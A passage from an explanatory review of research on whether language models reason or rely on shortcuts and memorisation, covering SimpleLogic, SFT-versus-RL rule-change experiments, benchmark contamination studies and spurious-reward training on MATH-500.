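At 80 rules, p is 0.927 and k is about 7. Balancing every rule count up to 110 would have needed more than 100 times the data. The researchers stopped at 80 rules, which covered 90% of the problems, and generated 5.6 million problems to keep 560,000.

At depth 6, balancing the rules-first training data raised BERT's score on labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%. The original model's score fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when it was tested on balanced problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute this fall entirely to the model's use of the rule count. But the model trained on balanced problems also scored 2.6 points lower on them than on the original problems, so the balanced problems seem to be inherently harder. The rule count probably accounts for most of the fall, but not all of it.

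At 68.1%, the balanced model was still far from mastering the procedure, and further balancing soon becomes impractical because features combine. In the rules-first data, the answer is yes for 90.8% of problems with exactly 15 facts. That share rises to 97.5% when the statements also average between 2.65 and 2.75 adjectives, and to 99.1% when there are also exactly 58 rules. The required k rises from about 5.5 to 20 and then to 56. Other combinations may require an even larger k, and nobody can list every feature that a network might use.

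Vompa and Tammet use a method that takes less computation, editing each problem into a near copy with the opposite answer. For example, to make a provable query unprovable, their program removes a rule that the proof needs and adds a useless one with the same conclusion. On rules-first problems, this cut the correlation between the answer and the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, but the correlation between the answer and the number of rules that conclude the query fell only from 0.49 to 0.13. A network could also learn to recognise the edited problems and apply the old shortcut to the rest.

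### Changing the sampler

Testers who cannot remove every shortcut from the data can still test whether a model depends on one. They keep the problem space and each problem's correct answer the same, but draw the test problems from a different sampler. This is a milder change than altering the rule, because a model that has learned the reasoning procedure can solve the new problems with it.

The formula for expected accuracy shows why the method works. Let p(x) be the probability of problem x under the training sampler, q(x) its probability under the new one, and a(x) the probability that the model answers it correctly. With the reasoning procedure, a(x) is 1 everywhere, so accuracy is 100% under both samplers. Otherwise, if no problem is more than C times as likely under the new sampler as under the old one,

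Σ q(x) · (1 − a(x)) ≤ C · Σ p(x) · (1 − a(x)).

The error rate can therefore grow by a factor of up to C. BERT's error rate at depth 6 grew from 4.5% to 42.7%, which is possible only if some problems are at least 9.5 times as likely under the labels-first sampler. The example about Alice suggests that far larger ratios are common. If the ratio were 1,000, a model with an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary fresh samples could fail on every problem from the labels-first sampler.

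The new problems should match the old ones in format, size and depth, and the tester should report accuracy at each depth, since an average would have hidden much of BERT's failure. A large drop in accuracy shows that the model lacks the full procedure, but a pass only rules out shortcuts that fail under that particular change. The BERT trained on both samplers passed on both but failed on the third. A pass also doesn't show whether the network follows one procedure or a mixture of rules of thumb that happens to work on both samplers.

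### Is a different sampler a fair test?

Any imperfect model will fail under some sampler. A tester could collect the 4.5% of depth-6 problems that BERT got wrong, draw only from those, and report a score of zero. The test is therefore fair only if the tester chooses the new sampler without looking at the model's mistakes. The labels-first sampler meets this condition because it is a natural way to write logic problems and doesn't depend on which problems BERT gets wrong.

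Labels-first problems might also be harder, although they are about the same size, with an average of 38 rules against 35 in Vompa and Tammet's versions of the samplers, before any balancing by depth. The BERT trained on them scored 99.0% at depth 6, so a network of that size can score well on them, though that model may have used shortcuts of its own. The hand-built BERT is a better comparison, because its accuracy does not fall when the sampler changes. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar contrast in regression tasks, where the model must infer a numerical relationship from examples. Transformers were nearly perfect on familiar distributions but got abruptly worse after a moderate shift, even though classical methods can extrapolate exactly in those settings.

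Whether the failure matters depends on what the model is for. If all its problems will come from the training sampler, fresh-sample accuracy is the right measure and a shortcut does no harm. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) cites the SimpleLogic result in support of a stricter standard, under which general intelligence requires exact learning and not just a high average score. That standard seems right for a claim that a model "can reason", because deduction is supposed to work wherever the problem comes from.

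### Models that write out their steps

BERT had to answer in a single pass, without writing out intermediate results. Vompa and Tammet tested whether this was the cause by training eight-layer networks on rules-first problems up to depth 6, some to answer directly and some to write out the forward chaining first. They also tried three aids: the edited near copies, a design that processes each part of the problem using both earlier and later parts, and joint training on direct answers and written steps. The table gives percentage accuracy over depths 0 to 6, with the rules-first score before the labels-first one.

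| Training | Direct answer | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| No aids | 87.9 / 56.8 | 95.4 / 81.1 |
| Edited near copies only | 55.7 / 58.2 | 99.1 / 94.5 |
| All three aids | 98.4 / 85.7 | 99.9 / 97.4 |
| All three aids, 128 layers | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

Without aids, changing the sampler lowered accuracy by 31 points when the network answered directly and by 14 when it wrote out the steps. Adding the edited copies to the written steps reduced the loss to about 5 points. With direct answers, the same copies lowered accuracy on ordinary rules-first problems almost to chance, which suggests that the network had relied on shortcuts for most of its original 87.9%. Once the shortcuts stopped working, it learned no other method unless it also trained on written steps.

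Most of these figures come from single training runs, so differences of a few points mean little. One setup that scored 81.0% on labels-first problems in the main comparison averaged 76.9% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8. The networks had an advantage over ordinary language models because their input marked each word as a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query.

The 128-layer network's results show that training can overcome the change of sampler, even for direct answers. The network was less accurate on larger problems. On labels-first problems with up to 60 adjectives and depths of 7 to 12, it scored 78.0% with direct answers and 83.0% with written steps.

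A model's written reasoning steps can also reflect shortcuts. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model that trained on two-step letter puzzles and learned the usual number of steps as a fixed template, so it still produced an answer of two-step length when one step was enough.

The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Vompa and Tammet trained their best networks further with rewards for correct answers. One common method made no meaningful difference to generalisation, and another made it worse on deeper problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports better results on a simpler task, following a chain of 12 links. A model trained only on examples that needed at most four steps solved every test example, including those that needed up to 11, by moving along the chain one link at a time. The theory behind this result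 requires the training data to include enough simple examples, so here too the choice of sampler determines what the model learns.

Large models not specially trained on SimpleLogic handle the change of sampler much better when they can write out their reasoning. Vompa and Tammet found that Qwen 3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, scored above 90% on both kinds of problem. When the models of this size that they tested had to answer directly, they fell to chance on labels-first problems from depth 2 onward. In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 100% on similar problems up to depth 11, both with ordinary adjectives and with random strings in their place. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from the same year, scored 93% with ordinary words and about 65% with random strings. That comparison changed the vocabulary rather than the sampler,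 so it shows a dependence on familiar words but is only indirect evidence about shortcuts like BERT's.

The best models of late 2026 are stronger than any of these and are very unlikely to struggle with SimpleLogic. But GPT-5 and Qwen 3 answered from general ability, without fine-tuning on either sampler. Roy and colleagues fine-tuned a small current model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 40,000 problems up to depth 7. On problems up to depth 11, it scored 73% when they used ordinary words and 53% when they used random strings, so a recent design and fine-tuning on the task were not enough to produce the reasoning procedure. Neither study fine-tuned a large reasoning model on one sampler and tested it on the other, which would show whether fine-tuning can still teach such a model a shortcut.

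## When the rule changes: does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

The best-known claim about memorisation in fine-tuning comes from tests that change the rule, not just the sampler. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model on two tasks under one rule and tested it under another. Reinforcement learning (RL) raised accuracy under the new rule, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) lowered it, in one case almost to zero.

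The title became a slogan, which Lambert (2026) still teaches in the 29 November 2026 edition of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. SFT models often do well on new problems that follow their training rule, as BERT did on the logic problems of the previous section, so the slogan is misleading if read as a claim about fresh samples in general. In most of these experiments, the SFT models failed to apply a different rule that the prompt had just stated.

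### Two tasks with a second rule

In the card game, the model gets four playing cards and must combine their values by arithmetic to make 24, using each card once. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contains at least one of these cards. The prompt always states the rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer in training is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24. Under the new rule the same hand needs a different solution, such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24.

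In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets and picks an action at each point. In training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "east", but in the test it must name a relative direction, such as "left". The written directions often contain both, as in "turn left to face east", so the model only has to pick the kind specified in the prompt.

Chu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the task with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The table shows accuracy under the new rule, measured as the percentage of hands solved within the permitted attempts for the card game and the percentage of correct steps for navigation.

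| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

In the text version of the navigation task, the starting model already got 80.8% of steps right under the new rule. More SFT therefore took away an existing ability rather than failing to teach a new one. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure such losses rather than how well newly learned skills generalise.

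The fall to 1.3% may also overstate the damage. Moving forward is correct under both rules, so a model that only kept naming compass directions should still get the forward steps right. But an episode in this environment ends after two failed attempts, and the sample routes that Chu and colleagues print begin with a turn. If the evaluation worked the same way, the model would usually have failed at the first turn and never reached a forward step.

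In the card game, the gain from RL was small and depended on practice with feedback. During RL, the model received automatic feedback when its answer was wrong and could try again. Accuracy under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten attempts per hand, but by only 0.5 with one. The standard SFT examples each contained one correct answer and no feedback. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and feedback, and accuracy under the new rule still fell. They concluded that the problem was SFT itself rather than its data. However, those examples, like the standard ones, all used the same rule.

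Good scores under the training rule would be weak evidence of generalisation in these tasks, because neither task properly tests the model on fresh samples. The navigation tests with changed rules used routes from the same 1,000-route database as the training data. In the card game, four values from 1 to 10 can form only 715 combinations, and the full training set has 800,000 examples, so a lookup table could have answered almost any new hand.

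An experiment that kept the rule the same supports the slogan better. Chu and colleagues trained the picture version of the navigation model on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The starting model completed three routes. It completed 14 after RL and two after more SFT. The drop from three to two means little, but the difference between 14 and two is far too large to be chance. Part of the difficulty was reading the pictures. In the picture version of the card game, RL improved the model's recognition of the cards and SFT made it worse. After SFT, the model never scored much above 30% on that version, even under the training rule.

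### Prompts that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation for the failures under new rules, which they call the frozen-prompt hypothesis. If every training prompt gives the same values for the face cards, the sentence stating those values does not help predict the answer. The model can learn to ignore that sentence and use only the cards, which do vary.

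They tested it on the card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Sokoban training, the model answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". In the test, the prompt gives the moves new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. After SFT on bare answers, accuracy under the new instructions typically rose briefly and then fell almost to zero, much as Chu and colleagues had found.

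Such a fall could mean that the model can no longer solve the puzzle, or that it solves the puzzle but gives its answer in the old terms. Lin and colleagues distinguished these with "fake environments", which show the model the new instructions but score its answers by the old rule. Suppose the best move is up, the prompt asks for "1", and the model writes "Up". This answer is wrong in the ordinary test but right in the fake environment. A model that had lost the skill would fail in both, and one that followed the new instructions would fail in the fake environment, so a high score there means that the model can still do the task but is ignoring the new instructions.

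Llama scored 90% in the fake version of Sokoban, close to its 92% with the training instructions, although it scored zero when the new names counted. Its results in the card game were similar, at 68% in the fake version and 71% with the training instructions. Qwen fitted the hypothesis in Sokoban but not in the card game, where it scored 1% in the fake version. When face cards counted as 5, Qwen solved 23% of hands, compared with 61% under the training rule, so it was using the new values to some extent.

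The obvious remedy is to vary the instructions during training. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues named the moves with four random words and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards, none above 10. They also tried training on worked steps, alone and with varied prompts, and compared the results with RL. The tables give success rates as percentages, with Qwen before Llama.

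| Sokoban | Training instructions | Moves named 1 to 4 | Larger grid, two boxes | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 8 | 93 / 90 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 89 / 91 | 9 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, worked steps | 100 / 99 | 80 / 43 | 28 / 24 | 3 / 32 |
| SFT, both | 100 / 99 | 98 / 95 | 40 / 30 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 90 / 43 | 69 / 28 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

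| Card game | Face cards 10 | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 / 71 | 23 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 1 / 68 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 64 | 7 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, worked steps | 95 / 96 | 90 / 91 | 86 / 86 | 0 / 0 |
| SFT, both | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 89 / 89 | 0 / 0 |
| RL | 93 / 92 | 80 / 87 | 80 / 76 | 5 / 0 |

In Sokoban, varied prompts almost completely solved the problem of new names but did not help with harder puzzles. In the card game, they helped when face cards counted as 5 and hardly at all when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The second change requires arithmetic with numbers that never occurred in training, as well as attention to the rule. Lin and colleagues also tested hands that included a number from 14 to 19, where the meaning of the face cards does not matter. Models trained on varied prompts and bare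 answers solved only 3% or 4% of these. So the card test that Chu and colleagues used combines two difficulties, and a model may score low on it for reasons other than ignoring instructions.

These results also suggest that the models trained on bare answers learned something like a stored table of solutions for familiar combinations of values. Such a table would work when a king counts as 5 and fail when it counts as 13. It also could not solve hands with numbers from 14 to 19, but the models trained on worked steps solved 80% of them.

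The comparison with RL is less conclusive than it looks in the tables. The worked steps came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL on the same tasks, so SFT partly taught the models what Qwen3-8B had learned through RL. The RL runs on Llama went badly in Sokoban, even with the training instructions. Lin and colleagues also reported the version of each model with the best average on these same tests, which inflates the scores for every method. In the hardest card test, with five cards instead of four, Llama did better after RL (37%) than after SFT with both aids (23%).

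Varying the prompts during training also changes what the test measures. If the training process generates new names for the moves, a test with another set of names is nearly a fresh sample from that process. The model has already learned to treat the names as part of the problem, so the test no longer measures how it handles a kind of change it has never seen.

### Training on as many solutions as reinforcement learning

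RL may preserve instruction-following because it trains a model on its own answers. Lambert explains that this keeps each update close to what the model already does, whereas SFT pulls the model towards text from elsewhere. In experiments Lambert describes, the loss of earlier abilities closely tracked how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task (R² = 0.96). *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) similarly reports that, inside the network, SFT quickly added specialised features while RL largely preserved the original model's representations.

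If this explanation is right, SFT should generalise better when its examples resemble the model's own answers. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the source and number of examples affected generalisation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and measured its average score on 12 benchmarks in other areas, such as science, planning and common sense.

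Earlier comparisons often gave both methods the same problems but different numbers of solutions. In this study, RL sampled eight solutions to each problem, while the first SFT datasets contained only one correct solution to each. Hou and colleagues then gave SFT as many correct and incorrect solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 138,000 in all (39,623 correct and 98,641 incorrect). The original model averaged 33.8 on the 12 benchmarks, and RL raised this to 43.8. The table shows the averages after SFT.

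| Source of the solutions | One correct solution per problem | About 138,000 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% RL-trained model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |

SFT equalled RL when it used the right source and enough solutions. Hou and colleagues say that the best mixture did better than RL, but its 0.6-point lead is about one standard error of the difference, and each figure comes from a single training run. On a second base model, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

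Incorrect solutions may help because much of their reasoning is correct. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade 10,000 incorrect solutions from each source, and the graders judged the intermediate reasoning to be at least mostly correct in 82% and 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the incorrect solutions with correct ones did not improve the result. With roughly the same computation, training for several passes over fewer different solutions gave lower scores. Kopiczko and colleagues found the opposite with long worked solutions, so the value of repetition seems to depend on the data and the training settings.

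Hou and colleagues show that SFT can match RL, but the good training data came from a model already trained with RL, so the result doesn't show that SFT can replace RL. With solutions from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed about seven points behind RL, even with the full number of solutions.

The benchmarks also limit what the result shows about memorisation. They are public collections with no known process for drawing fresh samples, so nobody can use them to calculate a generalisation gap for the training problems. They measure transfer from mathematics to other subjects, and their scores partly reflect answer format. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, the model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below the roughly 10% expected from guessing. It probably failed to put its answers in a form the scoring program could read. With one solution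 per problem, MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for 3.7 points of RL's 5.1-point lead over SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions.

### New examples of old rules, and new rules

A better design would generate the problems and test new examples of the training rules separately from new rules. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) did this with nine invented changes to arithmetic. One adds a constant to every result, so 123 + 10 is 138 when the constant is 5. Another negates the result, giving −133. A third reverses the digits of each number, does the sum, and reverses the digits of the result. This turns 123 + 10 into 321 + 1 = 322, so the answer is 223.

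In the fine-tuning task, unlike in the card game, the model is not told the rule. It has to work out the rule from a set of eight solved examples and then apply it to a new expression. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 such sets for each rule and compared it with the standard instruction-following version of the same model.

Training on all nine rules raised accuracy on the training sets for most rules, by up to 60.6 percentage points. On new examples of the same rules, the gains were much smaller, and for some rules accuracy fell. It dropped by 21.4 points for a rule that swaps two digits and by 14.3 for one that rotates the digits of each number. Only negation clearly generalised, with a gain of 55.1 points on new examples and 46.8 on the training sets. Neither the card game nor Sokoban showed this kind of failure on fresh samples under the training rules.

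O'Brien and colleagues then trained models on eight rules and tested them on the ninth. Accuracy on the ninth rule fell by 25.5 points when that rule was digit swapping and rose by only 0.4 when it was based on remainders. Negation was again the exception, with a gain of 31.3 points. Models trained on a single rule did worse on the others.

These results are good evidence that this fine-tuning did not teach a general method for discovering rules. They are weaker evidence about SFT as a whole, because the experiment covered only one small model. Also, only the standard version had received instruction training, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that training from the effect of the new fine-tuning. Some scores may also have fallen because the model had learned to expect answers that differ from ordinary arithmetic. In the digit-rotation problems, rotation often changes nothing,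 so ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to 65% of them.

### What a failure under a new rule means

Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples. But their tests with changed rules measure whether a model applies the rule in the prompt when it conflicts with the one from training. A model can fail these tests without having memorised any training examples. If it gives the correct compass direction at every corner of a street it has never seen, it has generalised the training rule and ignored the new one.

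Lambert therefore overstates the navigation result when he writes that SFT "destroys the spatial reasoning the base model already had" and leaves a lookup table from phrases to compass directions. The 1.3% score does not establish this, because a model with perfect spatial reasoning would also get every turn wrong if it answered in compass directions. Nobody has reported the navigation model's fake-environment score. Lin and colleagues did measure that score in Sokoban, and found that the model had kept almost all of the skill.

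Arithmetic gives an even clearer example. O'Brien and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model without the extra fine-tuning, on problems in which familiar symbols had exchanged meanings, so that "+" might mean multiplication. With 512 solved examples in the prompt, it got about 44% right, compared with 99.6% when meaningless letters replaced the symbols. The model could work out what an unfamiliar symbol meant, but the old meaning of "+" interfered. Its errors don't show that it had never learned addition, and the same reasoning applies to the puzzle models that failed when knights became liars.

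A model that fails under a changed rule may thus have learned the original rule fully, partly or not at all. A tester can often learn more by scoring the same answers under both rules. If the answers fit the old rule, the model still has the skill but is not following the new instruction. If they fit neither, the model may have lost the skill, or the new rule may require something extra, such as arithmetic with larger numbers. To find out whether the model had learned the original rule, the tester still needs fresh samples under the original instructions.

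The failure can still matter in practice, since people expect a language model to follow its instructions. But the evidence does not support blaming SFT itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, suggests that poor generalisation after SFT may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent inability, and the results with varied prompts and worked steps support that view. RL does seem less sensitive to those conditions, because in the experiments by Chu and colleagues it kept or improved the ability to follow new rules even though the training prompts never varied.

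## Released models: rebuilding a public benchmark when its source is unknown

The fresh-sample tests described so far start from a known generator, which outsiders studying a released model rarely have. Developers seldom publish their training data, and people wrote or collected most public benchmarks by hand, so no program can draw more problems from the same distribution. A high benchmark score may come from skill, contamination or both.

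When a benchmark's source is unknown, researchers imitate the process that produced it. They have paid people to write new problems to the original specification, turned existing problems into templates and filled in new numbers, and written programs that generate problems for a related task. Each imitation differs from the original, and that difference can change a model's score even if the model has memorised nothing.

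### New problems written to the old specification

GSM8K, public since 2021, contains roughly 8,500 word problems, including a test set of 1,319. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from language models. They matched the new set, GSM1k, to the old one in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. They also showed people five problems, one of which was new, and asked them to pick the odd one out. People chose correctly about 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

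The first version of the paper reported that some models scored up to 13 percentage points lower on the new problems, and a revised version put the largest drop at 8 points. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, lost accuracy at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which is consistent with contamination being part of the cause. But the models with the largest drops still solved many of the new problems.

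Some of the smaller drops may be noise. At 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on two sets of this size has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance could explain a 2-point drop but is very unlikely to explain an 8-point one. A study of dozens of models will also produce a few drops larger than 2 points by chance. The leading models' scores provide a partial check on whether the new problems are harder, since much harder problems should have lowered those scores too. However, a small increase in difficulty would barely lower the score of a model that solves nearly everything.

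### New numbers in old problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. This gave 50 test sets, each with one problem from every template. Most of the 25 models they tested averaged lower on these sets than on the original 100 problems, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o scored about 95% on both the original and the new problems.

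The study also emphasised how much each model's score varied between the 50 sets. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone would produce a spread of this size. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the highest and lowest of 50 such scores are typically about 4.5 standard errors apart, or 18 points. The expected spread is somewhat smaller here because every set uses the same templates, which removes the variation that comes from some templates being harder than others. If templates accounted for half the variance, the expected spread would still be about 13 points.

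The fall in average accuracy is more interesting, but the templates do not always keep the original range of numbers. One GSM8K problem asks how many bouncy balls a child received, given 31 blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 rings and a total of 62 toys. The answer is 14. The template for this problem draws the total from 100 to 500 and the answer from 85 to 200, so it cannot produce the original problem, and most of the problems it does produce involve larger numbers. A model might do worse on these because it has memorised the original, or because it is less reliable with larger numbers.

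Another version of the test adds an irrelevant detail, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. Irrelevant information easily led to errors, but a model can make this mistake without having seen the original problem.

Both sets are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o already left little room for improvement on them in 2024, and the best models of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger at mathematics. When a model solves almost every problem in both the old set and its imitation, its two scores are nearly equal whether or not it has memorised the old answers.

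### Large gains from random rewards

The sharpest dispute about a public benchmark concerns MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the mathematical counterpart of Qwen2.5-7B, with RLVR. They then replaced the usual reward for correct answers with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

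| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that accurate rewards did. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little with random rewards or got worse.

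Part of the explanation is that the starting score was low for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the untrained model scored 50.6% with its official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, and 72.2% without it. The model trained on coin tosses reached 70.8%, slightly below the untrained model's score without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default one, without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model should at least beat what simple prompting achieves before anyone claims that reinforcement learning improved its reasoning. Training with random rewards did not meet that standard on MATH-500.

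This still does not explain how the untrained model came to solve 72% of the problems, or why noise is enough to bring out that ability.

### Finishing a question from its opening words

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first part of each problem and checked whether they wrote the rest word for word. A problem can continue in many ways, so an exact match is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. The table shows the percentage of problems that each of three models completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text. Qwen3-14B-Base is a later Alibaba model that has not been trained as an assistant.

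| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 48.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AMC and AIME are American school competitions. Comparing AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 is especially useful because they come from the same annual contest and differ mainly in date.

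Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when it saw only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. With the full text it solved 72.2%, so removing the last 40% of each problem reduced its correct answers by only about a quarter. On LiveMathBench, it answered 2% of the shortened problems correctly.

These results show that the questions were in the training data, but they are weaker evidence that the model recalls the answers. One MATH-500 problem is to count the whole numbers n above 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the first 40% of the text, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, reasoned through it and correctly answered 7. It could have recalled only the question and then worked out the answer.

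A low completion rate does not prove that a benchmark was absent from a model's training data. Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems before it was trained as an assistant, and only 7.4% afterwards. The later training probably made the model less likely to continue a text, or weakened its recall, but it cannot have removed the problems from the earlier training data.

### A generator for arithmetic

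To test the effect of random rewards without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation. Its basic elements are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the fractions, squares and cubes made from them. It builds longer expressions by joining two shorter ones with a randomly chosen operation. Joining a one-step expression to a three-step one gives a five-step expression, because the join counts as a step. The generator produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

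45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81².

The large bracket equals 5 − 42,875 = −42,870, so the middle term adds only about 0.0004 and the answer is about 8,586.0004.

Many answers are long decimals, and a model would rarely earn a reward that required an exact match. Wu and colleagues therefore used a sliding scale. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b, the reward is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

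where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, an answer of 8,600 earns about 0.5, since it is off by more than 1 but close in relative terms. A model that ignored the middle term entirely would answer 8,586 and earn 0.9998. The reward therefore measures closeness, and a rising average does not necessarily mean that the model is following the whole calculation more often.

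They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each for training and 300 for validation. With accurate rewards, its average reward on the validation problems rose steadily and passed the untrained model's score on the best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable, and any gains were marginal on five-step problems and faded on ten-step ones. When the reward was one minus the accurate reward, performance collapsed. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never passed its own best-of-16 score, even with accurate rewards.

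The 300 validation problems are nearly fresh samples, but the published pseudocode builds expressions from stored lists of shorter ones, so a training problem and a validation problem can contain the same shorter expression. This overlap might slightly inflate the gain from accurate rewards, but it cannot explain why random rewards failed.

### Does the arithmetic result prove contamination?

Wu and colleagues asked whether Qwen2.5's gains on MATH-500 from random rewards came from mathematical ability or contamination. If ability were the cause, they argued, random rewards should also help on clean problems. The rewards did not help there, so the researchers concluded that the cause was contamination.

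The conclusion does not follow, because random arithmetic is not a new sample from the process that produced MATH-500. Competition problems require choosing a method and usually have short, tidy answers, whereas RandomCalculation requires many steps of exact calculation. The experiments also used different training problems, different forms of the accurate reward, and different metrics (accuracy on MATH-500 and average reward on arithmetic). Any of these differences might have removed the gain.

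Wu and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a feature of GRPO, the training method used in all these studies. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and scores each response against the group average. With coin-toss rewards, the updates to any response's probability average out to zero. But GRPO also sets a limit, typically 20% either way, on how much a word's probability should change in one round of training. Once a word passes that limit, clipping cancels updates that would move its probability further away and keeps those that would move it back. A word with a probability of 0.5 can pass the limit in either direction, so the effects roughly balance. A word with a probability of 0.85 cannot rise by 20%, because that would take it above 1. It can only fall past the lower limit and be moved back up, so random rewards tend to reinforce words to which the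 model already gives a high probability.

In a sample of 100 problems from each set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave high probabilities to the numbers in its MATH-500 answers, but its probabilities in ten-step arithmetic were typically near 0.5. Wu and colleagues attribute the high probabilities to stored answers. However, the model could also be confident on MATH-500 because it knows how to solve the problems, and less sure in the arithmetic because ten-step calculations are hard. Under their own account of clipping, the same contrast would then appear without any contamination. Clean problems that the model already solved with confidence would be a better test.

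New competition problems are a closer comparison than arithmetic. Shao and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers and rewarding at random each raised the AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, the substitutes for accurate rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and accurate rewards had a clear advantage. This fits the contamination explanation, but each contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points and the difference between 10.2 and 4.5 is fewer than two problems.

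Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, support the contamination account by comparing MATH-500 with LiveMathBench. Accuracy on LiveMathBench rose only marginally after training on spurious rewards, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that this small gain came from the model learning to present its solutions better, and that the larger gains on MATH-500 came from recall.

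They chose MinervaMath as their second contaminated benchmark because its scores also changed dramatically under spurious rewards. But in the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed only one of MinervaMath's 272 problems when given the first 60% of the text. Either the test missed contamination in MinervaMath, or random rewards can produce large gains without contamination.

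### A habit of writing code

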